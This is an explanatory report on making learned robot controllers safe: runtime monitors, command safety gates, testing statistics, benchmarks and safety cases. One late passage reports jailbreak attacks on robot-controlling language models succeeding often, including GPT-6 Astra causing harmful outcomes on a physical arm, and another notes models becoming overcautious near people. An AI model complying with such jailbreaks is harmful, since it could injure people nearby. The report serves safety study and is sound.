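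Engineers disagree about which method gives smoother movement. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters to avoid the jerks that come from switching between controllers, while Jäger and colleagues list rapid back-and-forth corrections as a drawback of filters. Perhaps both are right, since a filter recalculates its output many times a second from noisy measurements. Both methods start from the distance to the person, so if the perception model fails to detect anyone, the filter permits full speed.

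### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and drift

Another kind of supervisor checks for signs that the learned model has become unreliable. Small changes can make a model unreliable. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated test in which a new camera viewpoint cut one robot model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Such failures can come abruptly and without clear warning, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

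A typical monitor reads the model's internal activity at each step and calculates a score for how likely the run is to fail. Engineers record the scores of successful runs and set the alarm threshold just above them. If new successful runs resemble the recorded ones, this gives a statistical guarantee on the rate of false alarms, but not on the rate of missed failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) set its thresholds on a real robot from only ten successful runs per task, so the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee there is about one in eleven.

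*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on a robot model that failed about half its tasks. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of failures and successes that a monitor classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The best of five standard detectors for out-of-distribution inputs scored 76% on familiar tasks and 64% on new ones. The other four scored between 49% and 55% on new tasks, so they did about as well as guessing where engineers most need them. The paper's own monitor, which learned from both failed and successful runs, did better than all five on both kinds of task.

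Newer monitors can also give a reason for the alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's internal activity into features that correspond to recognisable events. For example, "gripper about to close" may become active while "gripper near bowl" does not, which suggests that the robot is closing its hand too early. In simulation, the monitor separated one model's failures from its successes almost perfectly, with half as many false alarms as a monitor that used the raw activity. The paper reports that the features also helped detect failures on a physical robot. The method doesn't include a way to recover from a failure, so the robot would still need a backup.

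These monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt anyone. A robot can hit someone's arm and still put the bowl in the right place.

Drift is harder to detect than a sudden change, because no single run looks unusual. In Negri's lighting scenario, the decline took three months. A robot can't measure its own accuracy directly while it works, because it has no correct answers to compare its outputs with. A drift monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as the camera and the laser scanner giving conflicting readings more often than they did when the robot was new.

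### Amazon's proposed supervisor

The baseline design for Amazon's warehouse robot has no such monitors, and its safety check can only trigger an emergency stop or let the robot continue. Negri proposes adding a supervisor between the human operator and the navigation software. One part monitors for inputs unlike the training data, drift, delays and failing sensors. Another uses a virtual model to simulate the robot's next moments and estimate the risk. A decision engine then changes the operating mode, slows the robot or triggers an emergency stop.

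| Situation | Baseline | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting changes and the model's accuracy falls | Robot continues at full speed | Robot slows to 0.5 m/s or less |
| Laser scanner's signal weakens | No alarm | Robot switches to its remaining sensors |
| Interference blocks an emergency stop | Sender doesn't find out | Sender repeats the command if the robot doesn't acknowledge it |
| Perception gets slower or less accurate | Operator receives periodic logs | Operator receives live figures and alerts |

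The graduated responses are a clear improvement over an emergency stop alone. Slowing from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s cuts the braking distance to a sixteenth while the robot keeps working. A false alarm therefore barely disrupts the work, and engineers can make the monitor more sensitive. If the robot could only stop, every false alarm would block an aisle, and Negri's list of unsafe actions includes stopping for too long.

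False alarms also affect whether people leave a supervisor switched on. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers let test pilots dive towards the ground and start the recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these trials that the system would not be a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

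Amazon's supervisor helps less with detection. According to Negri, the baseline already meets the requirement to detect 98% of hazards, and the supervisor doesn't change the perception model. The robot slows down if the monitor flags yellow vests as unfamiliar, but otherwise it continues at full speed, as it would in the baseline.

The virtual model has a similar gap. When a passing robot blocks the scanner, the model could keep track of a person the scanner had already detected. But in Negri's scenario the person steps into the blind spot while the view is blocked, so the scanner has not detected them. The supervisor would have to treat every hidden area as possibly occupied.

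### Checking a command before the robot moves

A robot can stay within its distance and speed limits while carrying out a dangerous request. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) introduced SafeGate, which checks commands given in ordinary language before the robot plans any movement.

In SafeGate, a language model first lists possible hazards. It considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each level, it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for harmful consequences after the task. It also lists important missing facts. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, which gives conditions for preventing the hazard.

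SafeGate uses fixed rules to decide whether a robot should carry out a command. It rejects a command, such as throwing a knife at someone, if it can't prevent a severe hazard. If a critical fact is missing or no template fits, it defers the decision and asks the user. Otherwise it authorises the command and draws up a "task safety contract".

For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", a contract might require the lid to stay on throughout (an invariant), the daughter to be sitting down before the robot hands over the cup (a guard), and the robot to halt if a toddler comes within a metre (an abort condition). SafeGate checks the robot's plan against the contract, then checks the conditions before and after each action. After a violation it halts the robot and refuses all further actions.

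Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 written commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and 47 ambiguous. They compared SafeGate, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with two language models on their own and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots' plans against constraints.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) | Ambiguous commands on which it asked |
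|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate stopped every unsafe command and blocked few safe ones. However, zero errors in 100 commands is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the same team wrote the templates and assembled the benchmark. SafeGate's handling of ambiguous commands is more worrying. It should have asked for clarification on these, such as a request to bring someone a bottle whose contents are unknown, but it authorised or blocked 72% of them without asking. Obi and colleagues don't report how many of those it authorised. GPT-4o alone asked far more often, but it also blocked almost half the safe commands.

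In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would also have had a perfect score.

The part of SafeGate that runs during the task has the least evidence behind it. Obi and colleagues tried it on a physical robot and report that it was useful, but give no figures. It also checks before and after each action, so it can miss what happens during one. If "go to the bedroom" is one action that takes 20 seconds, a toddler could run up to the robot and leave again without triggering the abort condition. SafeGate therefore still needs a speed and distance limit beneath it.

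### Can the supervisor make the same mistake?

SafeGate's fixed rules can act only on the hazards that its language model has listed. Most supervisors of learned controllers have a similar weakness. A supervisor that relies on the same sensors or model as the controller may be wrong at the same time.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any supervisor can do about this. Suppose a situation where the robot may drive on and a situation where it must not produce similar sensor data. Then:

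*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the chance that the supervisor lets the robot drive on when doing so is dangerous, and *β* is the chance that it holds the robot back when driving on is safe. *δ* measures how much the data differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If the data are identical and the supervisor lets the robot through 99% of empty aisles, it will also let the robot through at least 99% of aisles where someone is in the way. Even with *δ* at 0.9, it would miss the person at least 9% of the time.

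This limit applies only when the information is missing from the data. A laser that sweeps 20 centimetres above the floor may pass over a person lying down, and no software can then detect that person from the laser's data. The yellow vests are a milder case, because the workers are visible in the camera image but the trained model fails to pick them out. Different software might find them with the same camera, but a second copy of the model would not. *GURU* (2026) notes that the nuclear industry's main concern about common failures is faults shared by identical copies of software. The established defence is to use components with different designs.

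*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on a simulated car. The learned driving system was backed up by a separate obstacle detector, which grouped laser points by their geometry and involved no training. Engineers can prove which obstacles such a detector will find. More distant obstacles must be taller to be sure of detection, and this limit determines a maximum safe speed.

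The team made the learned system blind to an obstacle in the car's lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without the detector and in none with it. But when the obstacle was beside the lane, the detector often stopped the car unnecessarily, and the car completed only one run in ten. The team then gave the detector the learned system's estimate of where the lane was, which raised the number of completed runs to seven in ten.

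That improvement makes the system depend partly on learning again. If the lane estimate is wrong, the detector may ignore an obstacle that would otherwise have triggered braking. Bansal and colleagues correctly reply that the guarantee already doesn't cover a car with a wrong lane estimate, but the simpler version might still have stopped in time.

The team also assumed that the two systems fail separately. They created the fault by replaying driving commands from an empty road, assumed that the laser worked perfectly, and used only stationary obstacles. The experiment shows that a separate detector can compensate for a blind controller, but it did not measure how often fog or dirt would blind both systems.

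Engineers can also assume the worst about whatever the sensors can't rule out. Suppose a robot approaches a corner from which a person could step out one metre ahead, walking at 1.6 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the separation formula limits the robot to about 0.44 m/s, less than a quarter of the warehouse robot's top speed. This protects people whom the sensors can't detect yet, but not someone whom the robot fails to detect at any distance, because guarding against that possibility would require the robot never to move.

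For such cases, the best remedy is usually to restrict the robot to a smaller operating domain, such as an aisle that people can't enter. Requiring everyone to wear a vest of a tested colour is weaker, because it depends on every visitor complying and the robot may not detect someone who doesn't. Shutting people out gives up some of the flexibility that made the robot worth buying, so it makes most sense for situations that separate sensors can't cover.

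### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a poor backup for a legged robot that may fall over or a machine that has to keep moving. A fixed-wing aircraft can instead circle in a safe place, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone that inspects underground mines and must retrace its path and land if it loses its signal.

The place or the task can also make stopping dangerous. A driverless car shouldn't stop on a level crossing, and a robot arm that freezes while pouring hot oil keeps pouring. The backup then has to do something more complicated than braking, which makes it harder to verify. For example, a car that takes ten seconds to slow steadily from 25 m/s and stop on the hard shoulder travels 125 metres, and has to detect the lanes and other traffic all the way. It may be unable to do this if the backup took over because a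 sensor failed.

A backup can itself cause an accident. With a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore doesn't act when a component it depends on has failed, and its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. That ranking suits an aircraft with a pilot who can usually take over. A warehouse robot with nobody at the controls should normally stop when a sensor fails.

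Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved ways to end each action and test them by withdrawing the robot's permission at random points during the action. Random timing can reveal dangerous moments that nobody thought of, but finding short ones takes many trials. If stopping is dangerous during only two seconds of a one-minute task, 100 random stops still have about a 3% chance of missing them all. Engineers should therefore also stop the robot at moments they already suspect are dangerous, such as halfway through lifting a load.

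## Testing: what it can and cannot show

A test that stops the robot at a hundred random moments can miss a dangerous two-second period. Other tests have the same limit, because each covers only a sample of the conditions the robot will meet at work. Finding no problems is stronger evidence of safety if the sample is large and resembles the job, but it is weak evidence if the testers checked the wrong thing.

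### Meeting the specification and keeping people safe

Verification checks whether a robot meets its specification. Validation checks whether a robot that meets the specification keeps people safe.

*Verification & Validation for Autonomous Systems*, a New York University course (Arab, 2025), improves a draft requirement that a mobile robot keep "a safe distance" from people. Nobody can verify the draft because it doesn't specify a distance. The improved version requires at least 1.0 metre from "all detected humans" under all conditions, which engineers can measure. But a robot that detects nobody would meet this requirement however close it came to people. One metre is also too short for a fast robot, because the robot in the earlier example of separation monitoring needed 1.92 metres when moving at 2 m/s.

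Another of Arab's requirements adds a 10% margin to the calculated stopping distance. In the earlier example of a robot heading for a truck, worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance by 11%, so the margin would be slightly too small unless somebody updated the calculation.

Arab lists eight situations for testing the one-metre rule: a static obstacle, a person walking ahead, a person who stops suddenly, a crossing pedestrian, a blind corner, a crowd, a degraded sensor and a small object. The shelf carrier could pass all eight tests and still run over the worker who bends down while the carrier waits at a junction, because none of the tests starts with a stationary robot. A list of tests therefore needs to be checked against the hazard analysis.

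Engineers can sometimes prove that a rule holds in every case instead of testing a sample. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Researchers verified its decision rules by model checking, which examines every state that a model of the system can reach. But if a door sensor reports "shut" when the door is open, the robot can follow its proven rules and still do the wrong thing. Arab considers such methods effective only where engineers can simplify the robot's interactions with its surroundings enough to analyse them.

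### From simulation to release

A full test programme starts with tests in which failures are harmless and ends with tests in which they could hurt someone. Most stages replace something simulated with something real, and so check an assumption that testers had to make in the previous stage.

In simulation, the shelf carrier's software drives a virtual robot around a virtual warehouse. Engineers can run thousands of encounters overnight, including collisions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse from a US government robotics competition, with a floor robot, an overhead robot and four automated vehicles. Researchers used the simulation to check whether the overhead robot kept its distance from a human operator.

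Hardware-in-the-loop testing simulates the warehouse but runs the software on the robot's own computer, sometimes with the real scanner or brakes attached. It is good at exposing timing problems. In Negri's crowded-floor scenario, a simulation that assumed the normal response time would place the robot about 32 centimetres short of its actual position when the brakes began to act.

In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose, for example by unplugging a sensor, smearing a lens or delaying a message. The team behind the robot arm for catching space debris wrote 20 requirements for it, including where the gripper touches the target and how hard. When the team injected faults, the runtime monitors detected them. Such results cover only the faults that testers thought to inject.

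Closed-course tests run the complete robot on a real floor among dummies and moving obstacles. Wheels slip and loads sway in ways that the simulation may have left out. But dummies are predictable, so these tests don't show how the robot responds to people who do unexpected things, such as ducking under a raised shelf to save time.

In supervised operation, the robot does its real job while a trained person watches, ready to stop it. Intervening protects people, but it also means nobody sees how the situation would otherwise have ended. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how developers of driverless cars analyse each takeover afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed. Their answer depends on a model of what would have happened without the takeover.

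In a staged release, a company removes the supervisor from a few robots first, then from more if the results are good. Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing a new version of a learned model from activating it on a robot, so a company can approve a version and still run it on only ten robots.

Even a careful staged release leaves much uncertainty about how often robots injure people. Amazon's proposed pilot and six-month trial would together produce about 530,000 robot-hours if the robots ran nonstop. If nobody were injured during them, the company could be 95% confident only that injuries happen less than about once in 177,000 robot-hours. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 shelf carriers could still injure about 280 people a year.

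### The argument that driving cannot prove safety before release

Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. Their argument has four premises:

1. Before releasing a driverless car, its developer should show that it causes deaths no more often than human driving does.
2. Human driving causes very few deaths per mile. In 2013, the United States had 32,719 road deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.
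3. Showing by driving that a rate is this low takes hundreds of millions of miles, even if nobody dies.
4. A test fleet cannot drive that far before release.

It follows that test-driving alone cannot show what the developer should show.

The third premise is derived as follows. Let *F* be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, so the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>, if the miles are independent and the rate stays constant. For a very small *F*, this is almost exactly e<sup>−*Fn*</sup>.

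Suppose the car is just as deadly as human driving. The developer wants a distance so long that such a car would rarely complete it without a death. For a confidence level *C*, "rarely" means with a probability of 1 − *C*:

e<sup>−*Fn*</sup> = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the distance:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

For 95% confidence, the numerator is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. Dividing this by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. The same formula gives the limit of one dangerous failure in 22,000 hours for Agility Robotics' Digit.

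Good cars would often fail this test. A car that was twice as safe as human driving would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If the developer wants to show that a car is 20% safer, and to have an 80% chance of succeeding if it really is, the distance rises to 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give the figures for deaths and for two more common events:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
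|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human driving, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human driving | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The fourth premise is out of date. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 would take five months. Driverless taxis have since covered distances on that scale, but with paying passengers, so the evidence came after the cars were released.

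People can also reject the first premise. They might accept a lower confidence level, such as the 50% the car industry sometimes uses for components, which would cut the required distance to 64 million miles. They might also accept a car that could be slightly worse than a human driver if they expect it to be better. Both are choices about who should bear the risk while the evidence comes in. The conclusion seems right for anyone who wants strong evidence about deaths before the public is exposed, so it is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

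### When someone dies or the software changes

If a death occurs during the test, the developer can still support the same claim by driving more miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula, in the version that allows for failures, requires 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

The developer has to choose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 275 million miles, has one death, and then decides to carry on to 435 million. A car exactly as deadly as human driving now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again. Following Arab's advice to fix the stopping criteria before generating any test data prevents this.

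A software update is harder to deal with, because the formula assumes a constant failure rate, which an update can change. Strictly, the mile count restarts from zero after each update. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month, so with monthly updates each version would fall far short of 275 million.

Discarding all the miles driven before an update is too strict if the update only corrects a street name. Keeping them all assumes the update made nothing worse. That is hard to know for a learned model, since retraining it on night scenes may change how it handles snow. A fix may also fail, as may have happened when Waymo updated its cars to stop them passing school buses. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old record as background evidence, repeat every earlier test on the new version and release it in stages. But this relies on the repeated tests covering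 whatever the update made worse.

### Testing the difficult situations

Most miles a car drives are uneventful, so engineers learn little from them about its weaknesses. Scenario-based testing skips those miles and puts the car in situations where a crash is likely.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. If the car killed one in 1,000 of these pedestrians, this situation alone would cause one death per 100 million miles, nearly the rate for human drivers in all situations combined. About 3,000 trials of this situation without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car kills fewer than one in 1,000. The car would have to drive 300 million miles on the road to meet as many such pedestrians.

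The saving depends on the assumption that a pedestrian steps out once every 100,000 miles. If it actually happens once every 20,000 miles, the risk is five times the test estimate. The 3,000 trials also have to vary in clothing, light and walking speed the way real encounters do.

A scenario test can reveal gross incompetence with fairly little effort. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4, now an old language model, wrote programs to drive a simulated car through 500 scenarios. The programs completed 72.4% of them and had a collision rate of 4.1%, while human drivers completed 98.0% and had no collisions. But people do crash, and a clean record in 500 scenarios is consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.6%, so the test can't distinguish an ordinary driver from an excellent one.

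ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, offers a way to think about the situations missing from the list. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The shelf carrier drives down an empty aisle | The shelf carrier misses people in yellow vests, and engineers have found this out |
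| Unknown | Nobody has tried a wet floor, but the robot would cope | The robot also misses people in silver raincoats, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers can deal with a known unsafe situation by redesigning the robot or keeping it out of that situation. They then have to look for unknown ones through analysis, varied tests and operating experience until the remaining risk is acceptable, but it is hard to judge how many unsafe situations are still undiscovered.

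Testers can estimate the chance of a new kind of dangerous surprise by counting the kinds that have occurred only once. If a robot has had 50,000 encounters with people, and 25 kinds of dangerous surprise each occurred once, the chance that the next encounter brings a new kind is roughly 25 in 50,000, or one in 2,000. This estimate, which goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, holds only while conditions stay the same, so it no longer applies if the robot moves from a warehouse to a hospital, where it will meet different surprises.

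### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can also use software to search for dangerous situations. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) automatically generates scenes for robot arms, from static clutter to moving people, and uses them to test eight models that control robots. Generating scenes at random is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a van hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian steps out during a particular tenth of a second in a ten-second window, while the sun is within a particular 5-degree range out of 180. Random testing would need about 3,600 attempts, on average, to find the crash.

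A search is faster if each test measures how far the robot was from failing, as well as whether it failed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) calculates this distance for eight kinds of safety constraint. If the van passes the pedestrian at 3 metres in one test and at 2 metres in another, the search tries more situations like the second. *SafeVLA-Bench* takes its limits from physical references, standards, hardware or earlier benchmarks, and never from the behaviour of the robots under test. Otherwise, a habit that all the robots shared would count as safe.

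Such a search works less well for learned perception. If the network recognises the pedestrian in one image but misses them in a slightly different one, the van may keep a comfortable distance in every test until one where it doesn't brake at all, so the search can't use the margin to find the failure.

A search also produces examples of failures, not a failure rate. A hundred crashes found in simulation could all come from one situation that happens once in a million years, and a search that finds nothing may have tested the wrong situations. It can find only failures that the simulation scores. *SafeVLA-Bench* can't yet score closeness to people, heat damage or actual spills, which need additional signals, so a robot arm could pass without any evidence about how it behaves near a person.

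### Counting crashes and near misses instead of deaths

Less severe events happen more often, so their rate can be measured with less testing. Kalra and Paddock's figures for human driving include 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, about 174 for every death. If the ratio were the same for driverless cars, a developer could use the crash rate to estimate the death rate after a few million miles.

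There is little reason to expect driverless cars to have the same ratio of minor to serious crashes as human drivers. A car that never gets distracted could avoid most parking scrapes and still fail to recognise a pedestrian at night, and its crash rate would then make it look much safer than it was. Reporting also differs, since a driverless car can record every scrape, while Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of ordinary crashes go unreported.

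A small number of crashes is weak evidence of how safe a fleet is. From 2009 to 2015, Google's early fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had 11 crashes, two of which involved injuries. Human drivers would have about one reported injury over that distance, and at that rate two or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. An outside comparison found that the fleet might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

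Near misses, such as passing within half a metre of someone at speed, are even more common, but the robot usually records them with its own sensors. A robot that brakes for shadows logs many false near misses, while one that passes 20 centimetres from a worker without detecting them logs nothing. Near misses are better evidence when a separate system, such as cameras on the warehouse ceiling, counts them.

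### Does simulation match the world?

Scenario tests and searches are only as reliable as the simulation they run in. Engineers can check the simulation by running the same software in it and on a real robot, then comparing the results.

Scores that Google DeepMind published in July 2026 allow a rough comparison of simulated and real-world tests. Its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER, gave instructions to a second model that controlled either a real robot or a simulated one. The older version, ER 1.6, scored 48.6% with the real robot and 37.4% in simulation, while the newer ER 2 scored 60.0% and 42.9%. ER 2 did better in both settings, but it improved by 11.4 points with the real robot and only 5.5 in simulation. The tasks may have differed between the two settings, which would explain some of the gap. Still, simulation looks more useful here for choosing between versions than for predicting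 how often a robot will succeed.

People are especially hard to simulate. *LEASH* (2026) tested robots run by general-purpose models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, and some of the models became overly cautious when real people were present. The simulation overstated how useful the robots were, which is better than overstating how safe they were. But the models still behaved differently around real people, which is where safety matters.

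A simulation can also be accurate for ordinary driving but wrong in more difficult conditions, such as when tyres slide or a scanner's beam hits a shiny floor at a shallow angle. Engineers therefore need to compare simulated and real results in the situations that the safety argument depends on, and repeat a sample of the simulated failures on a closed course. If a failure doesn't recur there, the simulation may be wrong. Dangers that the simulation leaves out are harder to find because they cause no simulated failures to investigate.

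### Testing whether a model recognises danger

A robot that takes spoken orders also has to recognise dangerous orders and scenes. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which has three parts.

The first part has 319 short texts based on injury reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, and judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would help. The second part has 287 AI-generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, and the model has to identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. The third has 164 images with a statement of the robot's limits, such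 as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. The model has to point to the objects the robot may lift, and any point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

The best models of September 2025 named the right type of injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with a top score of 74% for judging an action's effect. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower on videos than on text. When given images, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

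Those models are now old, and scores on similar tests have risen. Google DeepMind's results from July 2026 cover obedience to safety instructions and detection of people within a metre:

| Model | Safety instructions | People within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

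ASIMOV-Agentic, which came with ER 2, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's other software, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026). The announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives no score. The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak (November 2026), is the set of jailbreak requests that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the time, according to EconoTimes.

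Other attacks have succeeded far more often. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a study by Sun and Zhang (2026) in which human judges rated 72% to 94% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6 models as successful. On a physical robot arm, GPT-6 Astra caused the harmful outcome in all five tasks tested. These results don't contradict Google's, because the models and attacks differ, but a score on one set of attacks is a poor predictor of the score on another.

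### Why a good score is not evidence about injuries

These benchmarks mostly test a model's answers, but a robot can give the right answer and still hurt someone. It may correctly identify hot coffee as dangerous for a child and then drop the cup. It may also react too late. In Jindal and colleagues' video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment to step in were off by up to 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres in that time. The streaming version of ER 2 accepts only one image per second, so someone could walk from outside the one-metre zone into the robot between images, whatever the model's score for detecting people.

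The questions also poorly represent the situations a robot encounters at work. Jindal and colleagues started from injuries in everyday life, adjusted the mix of injury types, and removed scenarios on which human raters disagreed. These are reasonable ways to build a clear test, but they mean the share of wrong answers can't be used to estimate the number of injuries. A score of 93% for detecting people also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed people and how many were unnecessary stops.

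Training can also raise a model's score on safety tests. Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples of reasoning about a robot's physical limits, and these models beat all the leading ones on the team's safety tests. The trained models may have become better at judging danger in general, or mainly at answering this kind of question. Someone would have to test them on a different kind of task, preferably with a real robot, to find out.

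*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic test necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a weak arm behind a fence can be safe even if its model gets every question wrong. A low score is a good reason not to let a robot move freely among people. If the robot does well, that mainly justifies going on to physical tests.

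Google DeepMind engineers report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. But in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended uses, the company tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

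## Safety cases: arguing that a robot is safe enough

A warehouse manager deciding whether to let a robot into an aisle where people walk must consider the robot's stopping distance, the hazards engineers have found, and how people behave in that aisle, as well as the model's score for detecting people. A safety case sets out the reasoning that connects all of this to a conclusion. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) follows the standard UL 4600 in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

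A checklist records whether engineers completed certain steps, such as testing the emergency stop, and a certificate records that an assessor found a product to meet a standard. Unlike a safety case, neither has to include an argument that those steps make the robot safe in a particular building. If schoolchildren tour the warehouse, the shelf carrier's checklist and certificate remain valid, but a safety case that assumes only trained adults are present no longer applies.

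### A small case for the shelf carrier

Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain the main parts of a safety case as answers to three questions: what does "safe" mean (the claim), why do the developers think the robot is safe (the argument), and where are the data (the evidence)? The developers should also state their assumptions.

Suppose the top claim is that a fleet of 10,000 shelf carriers will injure at most one worker a year by failing to stop. Three smaller claims support it:

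| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults disable the stop function at most 5 times in 10 million hours | Suppliers' failure rates for the scanner, controller and brakes | Assumes that the warehouse maintains the brakes |
| When that happens, someone is in the way at most one time in 50 | A two-week count of people in one warehouse | Other sites, or the weeks before Christmas, may be busier |
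| When the hardware works, the robot misses at most one person in a million | 3,000 test encounters without a miss | Far too few tests, and nobody in them bends down |

The argument connects these claims to the top one. As in the earlier fleet calculation, hardware faults injure one worker every two years. If each robot also has someone in its path once an hour, the fleet has 50 million such encounters a year and fails to detect the person in 50 of them. If 99% of those people step aside in time, that adds another injury every two years, for a total of one a year.

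The safety case is weakest on how often the robot misses people. A test of 3,000 encounters without a miss shows with 95% confidence only that the robot misses fewer than one person in 1,000. At that rate the fleet could injure 500 workers a year, and ruling this out would take about 3 million encounters. The case also assumes, without evidence, that 99% of people step aside, and the table omits this assumption. Closing the aisles to people would probably strengthen the case more than further testing, because it would remove most of the encounters.

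### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. The case must also cover anything outside the vehicle that its safety relies on, which for the shelf carrier might include the warehouse's radio network. The standard contains long lists of prompts for hazards that developers may have forgotten. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the scope of the current edition, describes these lists as "non-exhaustive" and the requirements as a whole as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

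The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, as Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated when it published the first edition. Two companies could therefore both conform to it while accepting very different numbers of injuries.

Every safety case needs an independent assessor, but the assessor can be an employee of the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a main contributor to the standard, the assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team do the detailed technical assessment. The developer doesn't have to publish any of the case.

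### AMLAS: the argument for a learned component

A vehicle's safety case usually needs a separate argument for each learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York that divides the work of making this argument into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that goes into the safety case.

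1. **Scope.** Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. In one example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure. The component draws a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole person.
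3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, collect the data and check them. For the shelf carrier, this is the stage at which someone should notice that the pictures include no yellow vests.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, test it and justify their choices.
5. **Verification.** They check the finished model against the requirements from stage 2.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the vehicle and test it there, where a slow computer or a different camera could change the results.

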